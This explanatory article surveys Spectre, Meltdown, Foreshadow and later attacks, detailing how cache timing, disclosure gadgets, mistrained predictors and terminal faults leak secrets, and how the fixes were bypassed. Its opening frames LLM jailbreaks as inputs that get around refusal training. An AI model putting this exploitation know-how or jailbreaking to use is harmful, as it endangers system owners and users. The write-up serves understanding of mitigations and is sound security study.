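# Spectre's successors and jailbreak patches: fixing single attacks while the flaw class remains

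## How speculative execution leaks data, and what it means to fix one flaw or a whole class

Spectre and Meltdown are two families of attack on computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Both let a program learn data it has no permission to read by exploiting instructions that the processor executes ahead of time and then discards. Makers of processors, operating systems, compilers and browsers responded with fixes, but researchers kept finding attacks of the same general kind, many of which got around earlier fixes. Large language models have a history that looks similar from the outside. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and users find inputs, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. The developers block those inputs, and users find new ones. In both fields, a patch may remove the underlying weakness or block only the published way of exploiting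 it.

### Executing ahead and rolling back

Main memory is so slow compared with a processor that a value from it can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive, according to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018). If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor saves a checkpoint of its registers, predicts which way the program will go, and carries on along the predicted path instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction proves right, the processor keeps the work and the program has gained time. Otherwise, the processor restores the checkpoint and starts down the correct path, having lost about as much time as it would have by idling.

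A second technique, out-of-order execution, has a similar side effect. The processor runs each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, whatever its place in the program, and then makes the results final in program order. If an instruction is illegal, the processor discards the results of any later instructions that have already run. In both cases, running instructions whose results are later discarded is commonly called transient execution.

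When the processor discards speculative work, it undoes changes to registers and memory, which are everything a program can read directly. It does not undo changes to its internal, or microarchitectural, state, which consists of the caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data), various buffers, and the predictors. A program can tell whether data is in a cache by timing a read, because a read from the cache takes much less time than one from main memory. Designers had seen no security problem in leaving these changes in place, since no instruction lets a program inspect a cache.

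### One byte and 256 timed reads

Suppose the secret is a byte with the value 84. The attacker sets aside an array of 256 pages of 4,096 bytes each and flushes all of it from the cache. Then a short run of transient instructions reads the secret, multiplies it by 4,096 and reads the array at the resulting position, 344,064. To serve that read, the processor copies one cache line (typically a 64-byte block) from that position into the cache. The processor then rolls back the transient instructions, restoring the old value of the register that held 84 and discarding the result of the array read, but the line stays in the cache.

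Now the attacker times one read from the start of each page, 256 reads in total. Only the read from page 84 is fast, so the secret was 84. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) ran this measurement with the same value in *Meltdown* and found one cache hit, on page 84. They gave each possible value its own page because processors also fetch neighbouring data automatically, but not across a page boundary. Closer spacing would have produced false hits.

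Real measurements are noisy, so the sample program that Kocher and colleagues published repeats its procedure up to 999 times. Each time, it visits the candidate positions in shuffled order and counts a read as a hit if it finishes within 80 cycles. It normally stops once the leading candidate has at least five more hits than twice the runner-up's total. The unoptimised program still read about 10 kilobytes per second on a 2014-era laptop chip.

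### The disclosures of January 2018

What remains is to get a processor to handle somebody else's secret transiently. Kocher and colleagues described two ways. Variant 1 uses code like this in the victim's program:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The first line is a bounds check, which stops a caller from reading past the end of `array1`. An attacker who can choose `x` calls the code repeatedly with legal values, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed. When `array1_size` is not in the cache, the attacker supplies an out-of-range `x` chosen so that `array1[x]` falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it follows its prediction, reads the secret, and reads a position in `array2` that depends on it. The processor rolls back this work when the check fails, but the data it read from `array2`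 stays in the cache.

The second line of that code is a disclosure gadget, a piece of the victim's own code that leaves a trace of a secret when the processor executes it transiently. The attacker injects no code, and the program has no bug in the ordinary sense. The gadget doesn't have to come right after the check. On one Intel chip, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between them.

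Variant 2 exploits indirect branches rather than a badly placed `if`. An indirect branch is a jump whose destination the program works out as it runs. Processors predict these destinations from past jumps, and on the machines that Kocher and colleagues tested, the predictor did not distinguish between jumps made by different processes. An attacker could therefore train the predictor from a separate program, so that the victim's next indirect branch would send transient execution to an address the attacker chose. Any suitable instructions in the victim's executable memory could serve as the gadget. For their Windows demonstration, the team found a usable pair of instructions in a standard system library. They wrote the small victim program themselves but put nothing in it to help the attack. They confirmed Spectre attacks on Intel and AMD processors and on several ARM-based ones.

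Meltdown works without any misprediction. Operating systems at the time mapped the whole kernel, and usually all of physical memory, into every process's address space, and relied on a permission bit to keep ordinary programs out. On the Intel processors that Lipp and colleagues tested, a program's load from a kernel address raised an exception only when the processor was ready to make the load's result permanent. Until then, later instructions could compute with the forbidden byte, and two or three of them were enough to load a cache line that depended on its value. The team read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second with 0.02 per cent of bytes wrong. They reached this speed by sending single bits, because timing 256 reads for each byte takes far longer than the transient part of the attack. Operating systems soon adopted kernel page-table isolation, which removes nearly all of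 the kernel from each program's address space and leaves almost nothing for Meltdown to read.

The two attacks differ in whose instruction reads the secret. In a Spectre attack, the victim's code reads data it is allowed to read, but at the wrong time. In Meltdown, the attacker's instruction reads data that the hardware should have withheld. Page-table isolation therefore does not protect against Spectre, as both papers pointed out.

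"Branch predictor" is a collective name for several structures, and much of the later history turns on which of them a given fix protected.

| Structure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pattern history table | Predicts whether a conditional branch, such as a bounds check, will jump or continue |
| Branch target buffer | Stores the destinations of recent branches, to predict where a branch will go next time |
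| Branch history buffer | Keeps a running record of the latest branches on a core, which helps to select a prediction |
| Return stack buffer | Stores the return addresses of the latest function calls, to predict where a return instruction will go |

### A classification with empty cells

Within months the list of attacks had grown, and their names had become misleading. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) classified them by what triggers the transient execution rather than by the channel through which the data then escapes. Spectre-type attacks start from a wrong prediction, while Meltdown-type attacks start from a faulting instruction whose data the processor passes on regardless. Spectre-type attacks are divided by the structure that makes the wrong prediction, which can be the pattern history table, the branch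 target buffer, the return stack buffer, or the unit that predicts whether a load depends on an earlier, unfinished store. They are divided further by whether the predictor is trained inside the victim's process or in another one, and at the victim's own branch or at a different branch whose address the predictor treats as the same. Meltdown-type attacks are divided by the kind of exception and, for page faults, by the permission bit that the processor ignored.

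The scheme corrected at least one misclassification. An attack that transiently overwrites read-only memory had been called Spectre variant 1.2, but it starts from a page fault and involves no prediction, so a defence against misprediction would not stop it.

The team tested gaps in the scheme, and the revised version of May 2019 lists six attacks that earlier work had overlooked. Two are Meltdown-type attacks. One bypasses memory protection keys, which a program uses to lock parts of its own memory. The other bypasses the hardware instructions for checking array bounds, and was the first Meltdown-type leak demonstrated on AMD processors. The remaining four attacks train predictors in new ways. Three train the pattern history table, which researchers had until then trained only by running the victim's own branch, and one trains the branch target buffer. The team ran the training experiments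 with all defences switched off, so the results show that the predictors can be trained in these ways but only suggest that some deployed fixes would fail.

The tests of Meltdown-type attacks on fully patched machines are stronger evidence. The bounds-check attack still worked on an AMD processor and on three generations of Intel chips. The attack on read-only memory also worked on those Intel chips, and the protection-key attack worked on a rented Amazon server. All of these attacks stay within one privilege level. They threatened programs that confine untrusted code inside their own process, but the boundary between programs and the kernel held. The team concluded that most Spectre defences, including deployed ones, could not fully stop every variant. Part of that conclusion rests on argument rather than tests, because many of the proposed defences required hardware that nobody had built.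 The team also noted that researchers had shown most Spectre-type attacks only in controlled settings, since usable gadgets in real software are hard to find.

### Why the variants multiply

Five years after the first disclosures, *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) described a combinatorial explosion of attacks. Randal attributed it to the three parts of a Spectre-type attack, which an attacker can choose almost independently. The first is a trigger for the wrong speculation, and potentially any predictor can provide one. The second is transiently executed code that accesses the secret and leaves a trace, which can take many forms. The third is a shared part of the processor where the attacker can observe that trace.

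Her tables list seven triggers and thirteen channels. The channels include several levels of cache, the buffer that stores address translations, competition between two threads for the same arithmetic unit, and the processor's performance counters. The branch target buffer appears on both lists because an attacker can poison it to start an attack or time it to finish one. This gives ninety-one possible pairings, not counting different gadgets, though nobody has demonstrated them all and some triggers are far weaker than others. A defence that hides all transient changes to the cache closes some of the channels but leaves every trigger in place.

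Kocher and colleagues had said as much at the outset. They listed other ways for the data to get out, among them traffic on the memory bus and a multiplier that is still busy, and concluded that countermeasures limited to the cache would probably not be enough. They called any software or microcode countermeasure a stop-gap. (Microcode is the updatable layer of instructions inside a processor.)

Meltdown-type leaks proved easier to fix. Randal's remedy is to check permission first and let no later instruction use the data until the check succeeds, though the exception can still come late. Canella and colleagues found that replacing the forbidden data with a dummy value is also enough, as AMD's processors already did for the original attack. This kind of remedy doesn't work for Spectre, because the victim is allowed to access the data and so no check fails. Randal also cautions that a particular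 chip can implement a safe design incorrectly.

### Instance fixes and class fixes

Every attack needs certain conditions, such as a trained predictor, a gadget, a mapped kernel page or a precise clock. A fix removes one of these conditions. A class fix removes a condition that every attack in a stated class needs, while an instance fix removes one that the published attack needs but at least one other attack in the class does not. These terms are not standard in the field, though Canella and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they object that many defences obstruct one covert channel and leave the cause of the leak in place.

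"Every attack" in this definition includes attacks that nobody has found yet. One counterexample can therefore refute a claim to have fixed a class, and supporting the claim requires an argument about the mechanism. A long period without new attacks after a patch is weak evidence that the class is fixed.

The other consequence is that whether a fix counts as a class fix depends on the choice of *K*. Lipp and colleagues tried their attack on AMD and ARM processors and could not extract kernel memory, though they allowed that a faster version might succeed. Their harmless test program, the one with the value 84, worked reliably on both. So discarded execution left traces on those chips, but as far as the team could tell, faulting loads did not pass on kernel data. If an Intel processor were redesigned so that every faulting load yielded zero, that would be a class fix for "faulting loads pass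 on data" but only an instance fix for the wider class "discarded execution leaves traces", which includes all of Spectre.

Even the limits of the narrower class are disputed. Canella and colleagues tested kinds of exception other than faults, found no leaks, and proposed that Meltdown-type leakage occurs only with faults. In the same month as their revision, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) reported a trigger that earlier work had ignored, the microcode assist, which is an internal routine that the processor runs to finish an awkward instruction. Randal lists *Fallout* twice, once among the Meltdown variants under page faults and once among the attacks beyond Meltdown, with assists as the trigger. It seems better to include assisted loads in the class along with faulting ones, because in both cases a load passes on data it should not. Under that definition, a fix that deals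 only with faults is an instance fix.

Someone can cheat by defining a class so narrowly that every patch fixes all of it, or so broadly that no patch does. Defining the class by its cause before looking at the next attack, and keeping that definition afterward, prevents this.

A later attack can succeed in three ways, and the difference matters when judging a fix. A bypass succeeds even though the mitigation is active and working as designed. Canella and colleagues give the example of a barrier instruction placed after a bounds check. The barrier stops later instructions from executing, but by then the processor may have powered up its vector unit or fetched the code beyond the barrier, and either can leak information. A sidestep takes a path that the mitigation never covered. The protection-key attack sidesteps page-table isolation, which separates programs from the kernel but does not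 enforce boundaries inside a program. An implementation fault occurs when the mitigation does not do what its specification says. Randal mentions SpecTerminator, a research design that was supposed to suppress certain address-translation requests during speculation; an independent evaluation found that the implementation did not suppress them. A corrected version can fix such a fault, whereas a bypass is evidence against the idea behind the mitigation.

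To understand a fix and the attack that followed it, we need to know what the fix removed, what it left in place, and how the next attack used what remained. *Spectre Attacks* includes a small example. Google's Chrome browser deliberately reduced the precision of its high-resolution timer to discourage timing attacks by web pages. This removed one precise clock, but web pages could still run a second thread with shared memory. Kocher and colleagues had such a thread count down continuously, used the counter as a clock, and recovered private memory from the browser's process.

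## Spectre variant 1: compiler and source-code patches for known code patterns

Variant 1 exploits ordinary `if` statements by getting a processor to run past a bounds check. Most processors have no way to turn off prediction for these statements, and Microsoft (2018) told developers that every affected processor would need software changes. Fixing the flaw therefore meant finding the dangerous `if` statements in existing programs and repairing them one at a time.

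### Repairing a single branch

Here is the standard vulnerable code after a developer has added a barrier on line 2:

```
1  if (x < array1_size) {
2      speculation_barrier();
3      s = array1[x];
4      y = array2[s * 512];
5  }
```

Line 1 compiles to three machine instructions, which load the array's length, compare `x` with it, and jump past the block if `x` is too large. Without line 2, a processor that mispredicts the jump would run lines 3 and 4 and leave a trace of the secret in the cache. The barrier in line 2 makes the processor wait for the result of the comparison, so it never starts line 3 if `x` is out of range.

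On Intel and AMD processors, the barrier is an instruction called LFENCE. Intel designed it only to hold back memory loads but, according to Kocher's *Spectre Mitigations in Microsoft's C/C++ Compiler* (2018), later redefined it to stop speculative execution. McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues object in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that LFENCE's workings are proprietary, so nobody outside Intel can check what else it stops.

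Index masking makes a mispredicted path harmless without preventing the misprediction. Added instructions compute 1 if `x` is in range and 0 if it is not, then multiply `x` by the result before line 3 uses it. The processor predicts the outcome of a jump but has to wait for the inputs to a multiplication, so an out-of-range `x` becomes 0 even on a mispredicted path, and line 3 reads the first element of the array.

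Masking slows programs less than barriers do, because only the array read has to wait. McIlroy and colleagues at Google tried both repairs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A barrier at every branch slowed a standard benchmark by a factor of 2.8, while array masking slowed it by 10 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates masking's advantage, since the masks covered only array accesses. An optimising compiler may also delete a mask, because the multiplication changes nothing on the correct path. In V8, one engineer's new optimisation unintentionally removed protections that an earlier stage of the compiler had inserted. A developer who notices an implementation fault like this can correct it.

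Either repair, properly applied, stops the out-of-bounds read. But it is hard to know where to apply it, because a large program can contain millions of conditional branches.

### Fifteen functions, two barriers

In January 2018, Microsoft added an option to its C and C++ compiler, `/Qspectre`, that automatically inserts barriers where the compiler detects code vulnerable to variant 1. Paul Kocher, who co-wrote *Spectre Attacks*, tested it the following month. He wrote 15 vulnerable functions, compiled them with the option, and checked the machine code for LFENCE barriers.

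The compiler protected two of the fifteen. One was the sample function from the Spectre paper. The other moved the leaking line into a small helper function, which the compiler folded back into its caller, producing the same machine code as the first. The compiler added no barrier to the remaining thirteen and gave no warning.

Some of those 13 barely differ from the sample. In one, the code reads `array1[x << 1]` instead of `array1[x]`. The compiler produces the same instructions, except that one address is scaled by two and the LFENCE is missing. Other unprotected versions put the bounds check in its own function, add two inputs to form the index, or receive `x` through a pointer. One leaks only the result of a comparison. The attacker supplies a guess at the secret byte, and a cache line loads if the guess is right. Kocher judged these from the machine code and did not report running attacks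 on it, but the barriers are visibly missing from his listings. He also thought his examples made the compiler's protection look better than it was, since all his functions were simple and all leaked through the cache.

The results follow from the rule Microsoft had given the compiler, which described the published example. The compiler looked for an integer that passes a range check and is then used as an index to load a value, which in turn helps compute the address of another load. Microsoft had warned that there was "no guarantee" of finding every instance, and Kocher argued that no compiler could find them all. A compiler processing one function often cannot tell what values other code will pass in, and whether a piece of code is exploitable is undecidable in general. Protection therefore depends on how the compiler handles the many doubtful cases, which Microsoft's left unprotected.

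It did so for speed. Kocher added barriers by hand around the conditional jumps in the main loop of a program that computes SHA-256, a common cryptographic function. The program slowed from 94,857 to 38,476 iterations per second, a loss of 59 per cent. Microsoft had compiled all of Windows with `/Qspectre` and noticed no slowdown of concern. Kocher called such results unrealistically optimistic, because the compiler was missing many and probably most of the vulnerable places, and so omitting barriers that would have slowed the code.

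Microsoft reviewed Kocher's text before he published it and asked him to stress that a compiler cannot cover every instance without inserting too many barriers and slowing programs significantly. He agreed. The compiler team also wanted to hear whether developers would use a slower, more thorough option. Kocher proposed that the compiler insert barriers everywhere by default and omit them only where its analysis could show the code to be safe. Microsoft's analysis instead looked for code known to be dangerous, much as a filter looks for known jailbreak prompts.

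The 13 functions sidestep LFENCE rather than defeat it, because the compiler never put a barrier in the path. `/Qspectre` is therefore an instance fix, although the barrier it inserts could have served in a class fix. Microsoft's *More Spectre Mitigations in MSVC* describes a later option, `/Qspectre-load`, that comes closer to Kocher's proposal by adding a barrier after most load instructions. Developers have to turn it on, however, and Microsoft's guidance still describes `/Qspectre` as covering "a limited set of potentially vulnerable coding patterns".

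### Entry code and locks in the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel and of WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, chose masking. The blog Eyes Above The Waves (2018) considered it a major weakness of Microsoft's approach that programmers could not know whether the compiler had protected their code. A kernel developer who writes a mask by hand knows it is there, but someone first has to find each place that needs one by reading the code or running a scanner. At the start, people looked for array accesses behind bounds checks.

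In August 2019 the security company Bitdefender disclosed an attack on a branch in the kernel's interrupt entry code. When an interrupt arrives, this code checks whether the processor was running an ordinary program or was already in the kernel. If it was running a program, the code executes an instruction called SWAPGS, which replaces the program's value of a base address with the kernel's own, and the kernel uses that address to find its private data. If the processor mispredicts the check, it transiently skips SWAPGS and uses the program's base address, so the kernel's next reads go to places that the attacker has influenced. The kernel's earlier masks did not prevent this because they worked on array indexes and this branch involved none, so kernel developers added barriers to the entry code.

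*GhostRace*, published in 2024 by the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and IBM researchers, extended the attack to locks, which keep two threads from changing the same data at once. In Linux, a thread tries to take a lock with an atomic instruction, and a conditional branch then lets it proceed only if the attempt succeeded. An attacker can train that branch like any other. The researchers tested all the common locks that guard writing in the Linux kernel, and in each case a thread speculatively entered code that another thread was already executing, despite the lock.

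To turn this into a leak, they scanned the kernel for places where one thread frees memory while another can still follow an old pointer to it, and found 1,283 potentially exploitable cases. The attacker also has to halt the first thread just after it frees the memory, so they flooded that thread's core with interrupts from other cores, which kept it from resuming. Their demonstration used one of these cases to read kernel memory at 12 kilobytes per second. The scan alone doesn't establish how many of the others would work.

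VUSec proposed adding an LFENCE directly after the atomic instruction as a general repair. The change takes two lines of code and slowed LMBench, which times individual kernel operations, by about 5 per cent on average. A typical program would probably slow down less, since it spends only part of its time in the kernel. The Linux developers had no immediate plans to adopt the change, citing performance. Instead, they limited how often a program can trigger the interrupts. This hinders the published exploit but leaves the branch unchanged, and VUSec measured an attack window even without a flood of interrupts.

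In response to *GhostRace* (2024), AMD said that existing variant 1 mitigations apply. Intel likewise concluded that its earlier guidance was effective and nothing new was needed. Both are right in the sense that a barrier would stop the attack. But the guidance leaves developers to decide where barriers go, and in this case they had considered one at the vulnerable point and decided against it.

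### Why browsers moved to separate processes

An attacker who targets the kernel has to find a disclosure gadget in it, but one who attacks through a web page can supply the gadget, because the browser compiles and runs whatever JavaScript the page contains. To keep attackers from measuring the result, browser makers first made clocks coarser and disabled the shared memory that lets a second thread act as a clock.

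McIlroy and colleagues showed why a coarser timer could only slow an attacker down. A read from the fastest cache and one from the next level differ by about 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds at 3 gigahertz, which is too little to measure with a clock that advances every 1,000 nanoseconds. But a program can repeat the difference before checking the clock, and after 334 repetitions the total exceeds 1,000 nanoseconds. The team argued that this works for nearly any processor optimisation, because one that stopped helping after a fixed number of uses would hardly be worth building. Using a low-resolution timer, they leaked more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript, compared with over a kilobyte per second from a C++ program with a precise timer.

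They also developed a broader scheme than masking array indices, because JavaScript engines check object types and argument counts as well as array bounds, and an attacker can exploit all of these checks. One register holds the value 1 as long as the processor is on the correct path. After every branch, extra arithmetic repeats the test and sets the register to 0 if the processor has gone the wrong way. The code multiplies the address of every load by this register, so a load on a wrong path can reach only address 0. The team sketched a proof that this stops variant 1 in a simplified model of a processor. The scheme reduced performance on their benchmark by 19 per cent.

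Variant 4, also known as speculative store bypass, exploits loads that run before earlier stores finish, and it involves no check. A processor often has a load ready to run while an earlier store is still unfinished. If it predicts that the two use different addresses, it runs the load first. When the prediction is wrong, the load transiently receives the old contents of that memory. Suppose a program overwrites an attacker-chosen integer with a pointer. If the load that should read the pointer runs too early, it receives the integer instead, and the processor transiently uses that integer as an address.

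"Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of," McIlroy and colleagues wrote. Any load might return an out-of-date value, so there was no particular place to put the repair. Protecting even the slots that V8's optimising compiler uses for temporary values would have meant redesigning the part that generates machine code. They concluded that software could not effectively mitigate the variant, although their own attack was unreliable, succeeding between 0.01 and 20 per cent of the time. Intel and AMD offered a hardware setting against it, switched off by default.

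By May 2018, Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* assumed that a page's code could read everything in its own process. Chrome responded with site isolation, which puts code from different sites into different processes, so a page that reads its whole process finds no other site's data. Chrome then shifted its strategy entirely to site isolation. Intel also recommends separate processes to developers of other language runtimes. Because site isolation puts the secret out of reach, its protection doesn't depend on which branch the attacker trains or whether the attack uses a branch at all. It fixes the whole class of attacks that read within one process, provided the hardware keeps processes apart.

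### The attack on Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare, which runs servers around the world for other companies' websites, could not practically adopt that repair, because its Workers service can run JavaScript from tens of thousands of customers in one process. V8 gives each customer a separate compartment, called an isolate, but this is the kind of software boundary that Chrome's developers had stopped trusting. Cloudflare freezes the clock while a script computes, and offers neither threads nor shared memory. The company's *Security model* describes the service as resistant to the entire range of Spectre-style attacks, although its *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledged that no known defence was complete.

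The 2021 post introduced a compromise in which a monitor reads the processor's performance counters and Cloudflare moves any script that behaves like a Spectre attack into its own process. The accompanying paper, *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud*, demonstrated an attack that leaked 2 bits per minute and presented the monitor as fully mitigating Spectre attacks between customers.

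*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, published by Schwarzl and Pedersen in August 2026 and based on research from 2024 and early 2025, described an attack that got past this defense. The attack was a form of variant 1 that exploits a type check instead of a bounds check. The attacking script runs a piece of code many times on objects of the expected type, then passes it a different object with a forged layout. The processor predicts that the check will succeed and follows a 64-bit address that the attacker has placed where a pointer should be. The script measures time by exchanging messages with an outside server. Because this clock is slow, the script enlarges the timing difference with an access pattern in which one cached line causes a long series of further cache misses. The attacker could usually get the victim's script into the same process by sending that script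 a request.

The attack read a login token at up to 12 bits per second with 99 per cent accuracy. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), the paper that describes it, reports a 360-fold improvement over the earlier attack. The researchers attacked only their own scripts on the production service and found no sign that anyone else had used the method.

The monitor missed it for two reasons. First, it isolated a script only after the current invocation had finished, but a feature for long-lived connections let the attacker keep a single invocation open for between five and more than twenty hours. Second, it measured mispredicted branches relative to the processor's lookups of instruction addresses. The constant network messages increased those lookups, so the ratio fell below the alarm threshold and the script looked like one that was merely busy with the network. Schwarzl and Pedersen call this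 a limitation in the implementation, but it seems closer to a bypass, since the monitor was active and worked as designed.

Cloudflare changed the monitor to handle long-running scripts while they are still running. It also adopted a V8 feature that removes most raw 64-bit pointers from JavaScript's memory. This disables the gadget used in this attack, though Schwarzl and Pedersen expect others may exist. In September 2025, Cloudflare made a more general change and began locking each isolate's memory with hardware protection keys, so that the processor blocks any access made with the wrong key. The number of keys is limited, and the protection depends on the chip enforcing them during speculation, which the chip Canella and colleagues attacked did not do.

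### Chaining fragments, and what the guidance asks

To attack a program that does not run outside code, an attacker still needs a gadget in that program. Koruyeh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues noted in *SpecROP* (2020) that many programs contain few or none, and that researchers had sometimes inserted one for a demonstration. They instead chained several small code fragments, none of which would be enough alone. They borrowed the idea from return-oriented programming, in which an attacker overwrites the return addresses on a program's stack so that the program runs one existing fragment after another.

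A mispredicted bounds check can start such a chain if it guards a write. The processor transiently writes past the end of an array, overwrites a return address, and jumps to the attacker's first fragment. Compilers often add a check that detects overwritten return addresses, but that check ends in a conditional branch, which the processor can also mispredict.

The researcher Milad Esrafilian reported a new version of this attack to AMD, along with SymSpec, a tool that better detects usable fragments. AMD's bulletin of 12 August 2026, *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution*, lists all Zen processors as affected. AMD says that the work describes no new vulnerability and builds mainly on variant 1, and that existing guidance remains effective.

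As with GhostRace, that is true of a barrier in the right place. But the rule Microsoft published in 2018 matches code in which one load feeds another, so it misses out-of-bounds writes. It also misses the "half gadgets" described in *DualGuard* (2026), which read out of bounds but leave no cache trace themselves. Attackers can pair them with Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows.

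Following the guidance therefore takes continuing work. Developers have to identify all code that handles untrusted input, such as file parsers and remote request handlers, and work out which branches an attacker could train. They must add a barrier or a mask at each one, then rebuild and re-release the program. Libraries need the same changes because, as Kocher points out, one missed gadget anywhere in a process can expose all its memory. Scanners can help with the search, but Ling, Liang and colleagues found in *GadgetMeter* (2025) that existing ones often misclassify the code they examine.

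## Foreshadow and microarchitectural data sampling: leaks that survived the Meltdown fix

In Meltdown, the attacker's own load reads the secret, so an operating system can protect all programs at once by putting the secret out of that load's reach, whereas variant 1 requires program-by-program repairs. All the major operating systems did this with kernel page-table isolation. It stopped Meltdown, but two later groups of attacks, Foreshadow and microarchitectural data sampling, still leaked data from Intel processors.

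### What page-table isolation removes

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses. The processor uses page tables that the operating system maintains to translate these into physical addresses, which identify locations in the memory chips. Each entry usually covers 4,096 bytes. It holds a physical address and some control bits, including the permission bit that Meltdown bypassed.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* explains that the kernel keeps two sets of page tables for each process. The full set covers everything and is active only while the kernel runs. The other set covers the program's own memory and very little of the kernel, mainly the code for entering and leaving it. The kernel switches between the sets at every system call and interrupt. It also marks the program's memory as non-executable in the full set, so that if it ever fails to switch back before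 the program resumes, the program crashes on its first instruction.

Each switch takes on the order of a hundred cycles. Some processors can label their stored translations by process, so they don't have to discard them at every switch. Minkin and colleagues report that this reduced the slowdown on real workloads to almost nothing.

Isolation removes the address translation that Meltdown needs, but the processor still passes on a load's data before acting on a failed permission check. Isolation therefore fixes only one instance of a class of flaws in which faulting or assisted loads pass on data they should not. In *Foreshadow-NG*, Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) recall that people generally believed at first that strictly separate address spaces were enough to neutralise Meltdown-type threats.

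### Reading through an entry marked "not present"

Foreshadow, which became public on 14 August 2018, disproved that belief. Intel calls the flaw L1 terminal fault, after the first-level (L1) cache, which is the smallest and fastest.

Normally, the processor translates a virtual address through the page tables and searches the L1 cache at the same time. The low bits of the virtual address select a small group of cache lines to search. Each line has a tag with the physical address of its contents. Once the processor has the translated physical address, it compares that address with the tags and takes the data from the matching line.

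One bit in each page-table entry records whether the page is present in memory. When the operating system moves a page to disk, it clears this bit. The processor's specification then lets the operating system use the rest of the entry as it likes, for instance to note where the page has gone, and any load through the entry should simply fault. On the affected chips, a load does this:

1. The attacker's program loads from a virtual address whose entry has the present bit cleared.
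2. The processor stops the translation at once. It will raise a page fault, but only when the load is due to become final.
3. Meanwhile, it takes the address bits that happen to remain in the entry and compares them with the tags in the L1 cache.
4. If a line matches, the processor passes its data to the instructions that follow, regardless of who owns the line.
5. Those instructions leave a trace of the data in the cache before the fault arrives, and the attacker recovers the data by timing reads, as in Meltdown.

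Weisse and colleagues suppose that Intel compared the tags in parallel with the translation to save time, though Intel had not documented the design. They confirmed the leak on an Intel i7-6820HQ, both with the present bit cleared and with any of 11 reserved bits set. Setting a reserved bit also makes a page-table entry invalid.

The attack can read only data in the L1 cache, but all programs that run on a core share that cache, including those running at the same time on the two hardware threads that Intel's hyperthreading provides. An attacker who can get the right physical address into an invalid page table entry can read data that the kernel or another customer's virtual machine recently left in the cache. The method for getting the address into the entry depends on the target, and so do the fixes.

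### Enclaves

The discoverers were studying Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program keep code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system is not supposed to be able to read. Meltdown did not work on enclaves because when outside code reads enclave memory, the processor raises no fault and returns the value 0xFF in place of the data, even to transient instructions.

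*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how to avoid the substitution. The processor makes it only after the ordinary page-table check succeeds, so the attacker has to make that check fail. On Linux, an ordinary system call for removing access to a page does this by clearing the present bit. The translation then stops before the SGX check, and the processor passes on the real data from the L1 cache.

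The secret must already be in the L1 cache. A user without special privileges can run the enclave and let it load its own data. An attacker who controls the operating system doesn't need to run it. SGX has an instruction for bringing an encrypted enclave page back into protected memory, and the team found that it leaves the whole decrypted page in the L1 cache. The attacker can therefore read data from an enclave that is not running and whose code has no flaw, whereas earlier Spectre-type attacks on SGX needed a gadget inside the enclave.

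The team used this method on enclaves written by Intel and extracted a machine's private attestation key. Enclaves use this key to prove to a remote party that they are running on genuine Intel hardware. The researchers signed false proofs with the key, and Intel's verification service accepted them. Intel had designed the proofs to protect privacy by not identifying the machine that signed them, so an attacker could use a single stolen key to sign proofs for any number of fake enclaves until Intel revoked it.

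Intel's microcode update flushes the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave, and again after the page-moving instruction. That doesn't protect an enclave while it is running, because a program on the core's other thread shares the cache. Intel therefore made an enclave's keys depend on whether hyperthreading is on, and added hyperthreading's status to the proof so that the remote party can decide whether to trust a machine that has it enabled. When Weisse and colleagues wrote their report, they had not yet managed to repeat their attack from the other thread on a machine with the new microcode, so they could not say whether such a machine was still vulnerable.

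### The operating system

An ordinary program cannot write its own page tables, so to attack the kernel it has to wait until the operating system moves one of the program's pages to disk, then use whatever address remains in that page's table entry. By then, the memory at that address may belong to the kernel or another process. If the entry also has the bit set that marks a large page, the attacker can read cached data from 2 megabytes or even a gigabyte of physical memory instead of 4,096 bytes. An entry of all zeros is also unsafe because it points to physical address 0.

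The repair is for the operating system to change the leftover address to one where no memory exists. Weisse and colleagues give the example of a processor that supports 36-bit physical addresses in a machine with at most 16 gigabytes (2<sup>34</sup> bytes) of memory, so the highest real address is 0x3ffffffff. When the operating system clears the present bit of an entry that points to 0x1000, it also sets the top two address bits, giving 0xc00001000. No cache line can carry that address's tag, so the comparison in step 3 always fails.

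Linux uses a similar protection called PTE inversion. According to *L1TF* in the Linux kernel documentation, it is permanently on and does not reduce performance. The processor still forwards data through invalid entries, but ordinary programs on an updated kernel no longer have an entry they could exploit.

This form of Foreshadow bypasses page-table isolation. The program could still read kernel data even though the fix had removed the kernel's pages from the program's tables. The enclave form sidesteps the fix, because page-table isolation was never meant to protect enclaves.

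### Virtual machines

A cloud provider runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own operating system, which writes its own page tables. The processor then translates the physical addresses in those tables into the machine's real ones, using a second set of tables that belongs to the hypervisor. This second translation keeps the guests apart.

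A terminal fault in the first translation makes the processor skip the second and compare the guest's address with the L1 cache tags as if it were a real physical address. A malicious guest can therefore put any address in its own page table, clear the present bit, and read that location whenever its contents are in the L1 cache. Cyberus Technology's *L1 Terminal Fault Vulnerability* shows a guest under the Linux hypervisor KVM printing a string stored in host memory.

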